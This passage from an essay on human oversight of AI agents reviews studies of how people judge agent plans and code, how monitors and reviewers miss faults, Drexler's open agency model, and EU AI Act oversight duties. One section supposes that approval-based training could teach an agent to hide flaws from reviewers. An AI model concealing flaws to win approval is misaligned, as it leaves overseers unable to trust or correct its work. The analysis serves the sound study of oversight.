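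Many users had already stopped approving each step. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to check less in advance and instead step in when something looks wrong. They can catch visible problems this way, but they have no reason to interrupt an agent that is carrying out a bad plan smoothly. The plan may be the last thing these users judge before the work begins.

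### Plans that look fine

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how people judge such plans. In the study, 248 online participants worked through six everyday tasks with an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three plans were sound and three had flaws. Only some participants could edit the plan. Separately, only some could approve or correct each action as the agent worked.

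Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table gives the share who did not trust it, among the 127 people who could not edit plans. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded when it planned and acted without help.

| Task | Agent's plan | Did not trust the plan | Agent succeeded alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 16% | 0% |
| Paying a credit-card bill | Flawed | 16% | 78% |
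| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 6% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | Sound | 5% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Sound | 14% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 6% |

People distrusted about 13% of both the flawed plans and the sound ones, averaged over the three tasks of each kind. Overall, their trust was unrelated to the researchers' rating of the plan. The flawed plans were all for the tasks that people in a pilot study had found riskier, which should have made them easier to distrust.

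The researchers' rating is a harsh standard, however. The flawed plan for the credit-card bill worked 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The sound plan for the trip nearly always failed because the agent picked an itinerary that did not match the request. People did slightly better when judged by results, distrusting about 17% of the plans for the two tasks that almost always failed and about 9% for the two that almost always worked.

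The currency task is the clearest case. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. A tutorial had explained the one-action limit, yet 84% of people trusted the plan. The plan makes sense as instructions to a person. To spot the flaw, a reader had to think about how the agent would carry out the plan, which is also where Olson and Sarter's pilots did worst.

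Letting people edit the plan helped a little with this task, raising the success rate from zero to about 12%. But editing made the sound plans worse. Although their ratings started at the maximum and could only fall, the agent also set the alarms correctly less often, in 79% of cases when people could edit the plan compared with 92% when they could not. Editing also made the work more demanding and left people less confident in the plan.

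Overseeing each action helped more on the trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%. More than three-quarters of the people who did this still ended up with the wrong result, though they had the request in front of them and could correct the agent at each step. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

The experiment by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a long-outdated model, so its success rates are a poor guide to how agents perform today. The findings about people's judgment are more likely to still hold, since a better model's flawed plans would presumably look at least as convincing. The results show that people can't easily tell good plans from bad ones. They don't show that seeing a plan first makes people worse at this, because nobody in the experiment planned without the agent.

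### Reviewing an agent's code

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use agents at work, 12 of them from one large technology company. These developers put a lot of effort into plans but rarely watched the agent work. Before the agent started, many drafted the plan with it over several rounds, broke the task into small pieces or listed things it must never delete. One sometimes wrote the core of the code himself when the agent kept getting the plan wrong.

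Afterwards, several people judged the work by the plan they had agreed on. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this treating the plan as a faithful proxy for what the agent did. This is risky because a sound plan can still lead to the wrong result, as it did with the booking for the trip to Japan. Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and some trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know well because they couldn't judge its work. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and said every line "looked legit".

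*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people find faults in code when the tests pass. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Few of them had simply waved the code through, because in 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the required tests. The kind of checking made the difference:

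| Stage | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without such a targeted check. In 23 cases, they did only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running more examples without refunds would never reveal this fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

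The difference between looking at information and asking what would happen if something changed may also explain why skill in Python helped people find faults while experience with agents did not. People who know the subject know which questions to ask. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%.

Visible failures may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the faulty task. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so this is only weak evidence that the effect fades. If it does fade, reviewers of a reliable agent will be less careful most of the time.

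Reviewers also have limited time. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. Participants in Dissanayake's study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the short tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Nobody can review thousands of lines that carefully every week, so it is tempting to approve the plan and trust the tests.

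### Why approval is not an independent check

Suppose that 5% of an agent's plans are bad and that a reviewer misses 10% of the bad ones. Bad plans that get through then make up

$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.5\%$$

of all plans. If the reviewer misses 40% of them, the figure is 2%. An organisation that approves 1,000 plans a month would carry out 20 bad ones instead of five.

The two miss rates resemble the results for the sketchers and the automatic group on the flight to San Antonio, but they are only illustrative. If they held, an organisation that tested its reviewers working alone would expect them to miss five bad plans a month, when they would actually miss 20.

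Measured rates for people reviewing agents are worse than either of these. Participants in Dissanayake's study left 61% of the hidden faults in place, and about 87% of He's participants trusted the flawed plans. If 5% of all plans were bad, the bad plans that reviewers approved would make up about 3% of all plans at the first rate and 4.4% at the second.

Even these figures overstate the benefit of review, because they leave out what happens to good plans. If a reviewer rejects 13% of bad plans and also 13% of good ones, as the participants in He's study might have done if they had acted on their distrust, 5% of the approved plans are still bad, so the review has only delayed the work.

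A second check helps only to the extent that it catches bad plans the first one misses. Suppose 5% of plans are bad and two reviewers each miss 40% of those. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would together miss 16% of the bad plans, or 0.8% of all plans. If both read the same persuasive summary and overlook the same thing, they would still miss 40% of the bad plans.

Anthropic's experiment makes it possible to check this for a person and a program. Both judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and the published totals imply the following:

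| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the program blocked but only 5.2% of those that it let through. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the program's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they refused six. A shortfall that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The testers never saw the program's decisions, so they weren't following them. Some commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous, for people and software alike. Adding a human reviewer to the program would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

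An organisation can measure its own miss rate in the same way, by slipping plans with known flaws among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers miss. The approval rate doesn't measure this, because a reviewer who rejects 5% of plans when 5% are bad may be rejecting the wrong ones.

### What has changed since the route finder

Current agents should make a reviewer's job easier in some ways than that of Layton's pilots. Unlike the route finder those pilots used, an agent can respond when a user asks how the plan would change if the storm moved north, and it may give a useful answer, with a second route and an estimate of the extra fuel. The agent can also raise the question itself, which the route finder could not do.

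Rejecting a plan has also become much easier. A9 had to draw his own alternative, whereas someone who dislikes an agent's plan can type a sentence and wait for another. Beck and colleagues found that people accept more wrong suggestions when correcting them takes effort, so easier rejection should lead people to accept fewer bad plans. It may also be one reason users of Claude Code reject so many plans.

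Agents can also prepare material that makes their work easier to check. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that this material should depend on the task and the user. It suggests, for example, that an agent that has built data-processing software could provide a short note on how it treated missing values. Unlike general reassurance, such a note points the reader to a specific choice. But because the agent decides what goes into the note, readers can't rely on it to mention a problem the agent has overlooked.

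Other changes make the reviewer's job harder. A language model's plan comes with reasons in fluent prose, while the orange line on the pilots' map came with none. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. It also describes how an agreeable tone and a smooth exchange can remove the friction that independent judgment needs. Written advice of this kind misled even the trained doctors in Qazi's trial.

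People who approve agents' plans may also know less about the task than the pilots in the 1994 study, who had the knowledge to fill the route finder's gap. A developer who approves code in an unfamiliar language, or a traveller who approves an itinerary for a country they have never visited, may have no knowledge to add. Agents are most useful in these situations because they let people do things they couldn't do alone.

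Training could make matters worse if it rewards agents for plans that people approve. Suppose 5% of plans are flawed. Half of the flaws are obvious, and reviewers miss 10% of those. The other half are well hidden, and reviewers miss 70% of those. Flawed plans that reviewers approve then make up 2% of all plans. Training can raise the approval rate by removing the obvious flaws, which lowers that share to 1.75%. It can also raise the approval rate by teaching the agent to hide the obvious flaws as well as the others, which increases the share to 3.5%.

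Reviewers would reject fewer flawed plans in both cases, so a developer who watched only the approval rate would see an improvement. How far real training goes in each direction has to be measured, and it may differ between models. A developer could tell the two cases apart by getting independent ratings of a sample of approved plans.

A person who knows the subject and asks pointed questions is probably better placed with a current agent than the pilots were with the route finder, but someone working outside their field is probably worse placed, because they don't know what to ask and the answer will sound convincing anyway. No experiment has compared the two situations directly.

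### Rival plans, separate critics and a human choice

Some proposals would change who makes the plan, who evaluates it and who decides. The best known is the open agency model, described by the researcher Eric Drexler, which would divide up the work of a single agent that plans and acts. Several AI models would generate varied plans, separate critics would compare them, and people would guide the choice. Other agents would then carry out small steps within set budgets and deadlines, and further checks on the results would lead to revisions.

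Drexler was mainly concerned with powerful AI that might pursue its own goals, and he meant the model for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. But he thinks it also fits everyday tasks such as planning a trip, where the limited action is making the reservations. We can therefore also judge the model as a remedy for ordinary planning mistakes.

The evidence that rival plans help is mixed. Operators of uncrewed vehicles chose well between two plans when a display explained the program's reasoning, but several pilots found a better route to San Antonio and still went back to the computer's. The plans' mistakes also need to be independent. If each of three plans has an independent 5% chance of overlooking the reliability of a forecast, all three will overlook it about once in 8,000 cases. If they come from one model with that blind spot, all three will overlook it in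 5% of cases, and the mistake will look like a consensus.

One developer in Dhanorkar's study gives the same request to two agents and feels more confident when their answers match. This confidence is sensible if the agents were built and trained differently, but much less so if they learned from similar data. Drexler specifies the roles but not which systems fill them, so a single large model could in principle fill them all. Dividing the work this way would not by itself make the checks independent.

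The evidence for separate critics is stronger. Blood bank technologists made far fewer mistakes with a program that criticised their work, and Anthropic's automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands while people stopped 13.6%. However, both critics had a fairly definite standard to apply. Anthropic's check flags actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it would pass a safe, reversible plan to build the wrong thing.

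What a critic reads first can also mislead it, as the doctors' diagnoses seem to have misled the AI in Everett's experiment. Before reading the plan, the critic should therefore probably use the task and the evidence to work out what could go wrong. This is an inference from one medical experiment, and nobody seems to have tested it with planning agents.

Having a human make the final choice has the weakest support as a way of catching errors. Participants in the study by He distrusted sound and flawed plans equally often, and those in Dissanayake's study were confident about most of the faults they missed. Drexler rightly observes that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection, but a bad plan with an excellent explanation would pass. Drexler also thinks being able to understand a proposal matters more than understanding the process behind it. But the currency plan was easy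 to understand, and its flaw was in how the agent would act on it.

People still need to make the choices that depend on what they want. Only the user can decide whether a cheaper hotel is worth a longer walk. Rival plans help most with these choices, because they show what the user would give up with each option. It is a mistake to treat the user's choice as a safety check as well.

Users could also decide more before any plan exists. The related proposal *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* includes a system to help people's representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. An individual user could write down two or three things the plan must get right, and a test for each, before asking the agent to draft it. This is much quicker than making a whole plan and gives the user something specific to check. The developers in Dhanorkar's study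 already do part of this when they list limits in advance or write the core of the code themselves. It is unknown whether setting requirements first lowers the miss rate.

Limits on what an agent may do are useful even if nobody reviews its plans well. If a purchasing agent can spend at most $200, a bad plan can lose only that much. This part of Drexler's model makes no assumptions about anyone's judgment, but it doesn't help with actions such as sending an email, where the damage has no natural limit.

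### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is the main law that addresses automation bias by name. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Providers must keep overseers aware of this bias and enable them to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

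These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that ranks job applicants may therefore fall under the rules, while one that plans a holiday or repairs a website normally will not. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

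The evidence so far suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. Dissanayake's participants knew that the tests were incomplete, and participants in He's study had learned the rule that the currency plan broke, but they had no specific doubt about the work in front of them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law because its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A company that buys a system decides how many cases each reviewer handles in an hour, and that workload may matter more than any warning on the screen.

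The article does allow better measures. Providers could build oversight into the system by holding back a recommendation or showing the case against it, for example. But the article does not specify whether the person should see the machine's output before or after forming a view. Its strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This guards against one careless reviewer, but both reviewers still see the machine's answer first.

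It is also unclear how an authority would establish that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle such a requirement. An authority can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button and a warning about automation bias, but to find out whether overseers would press the button, it would need a trial with planted errors, like the one Anthropic ran on its testers.
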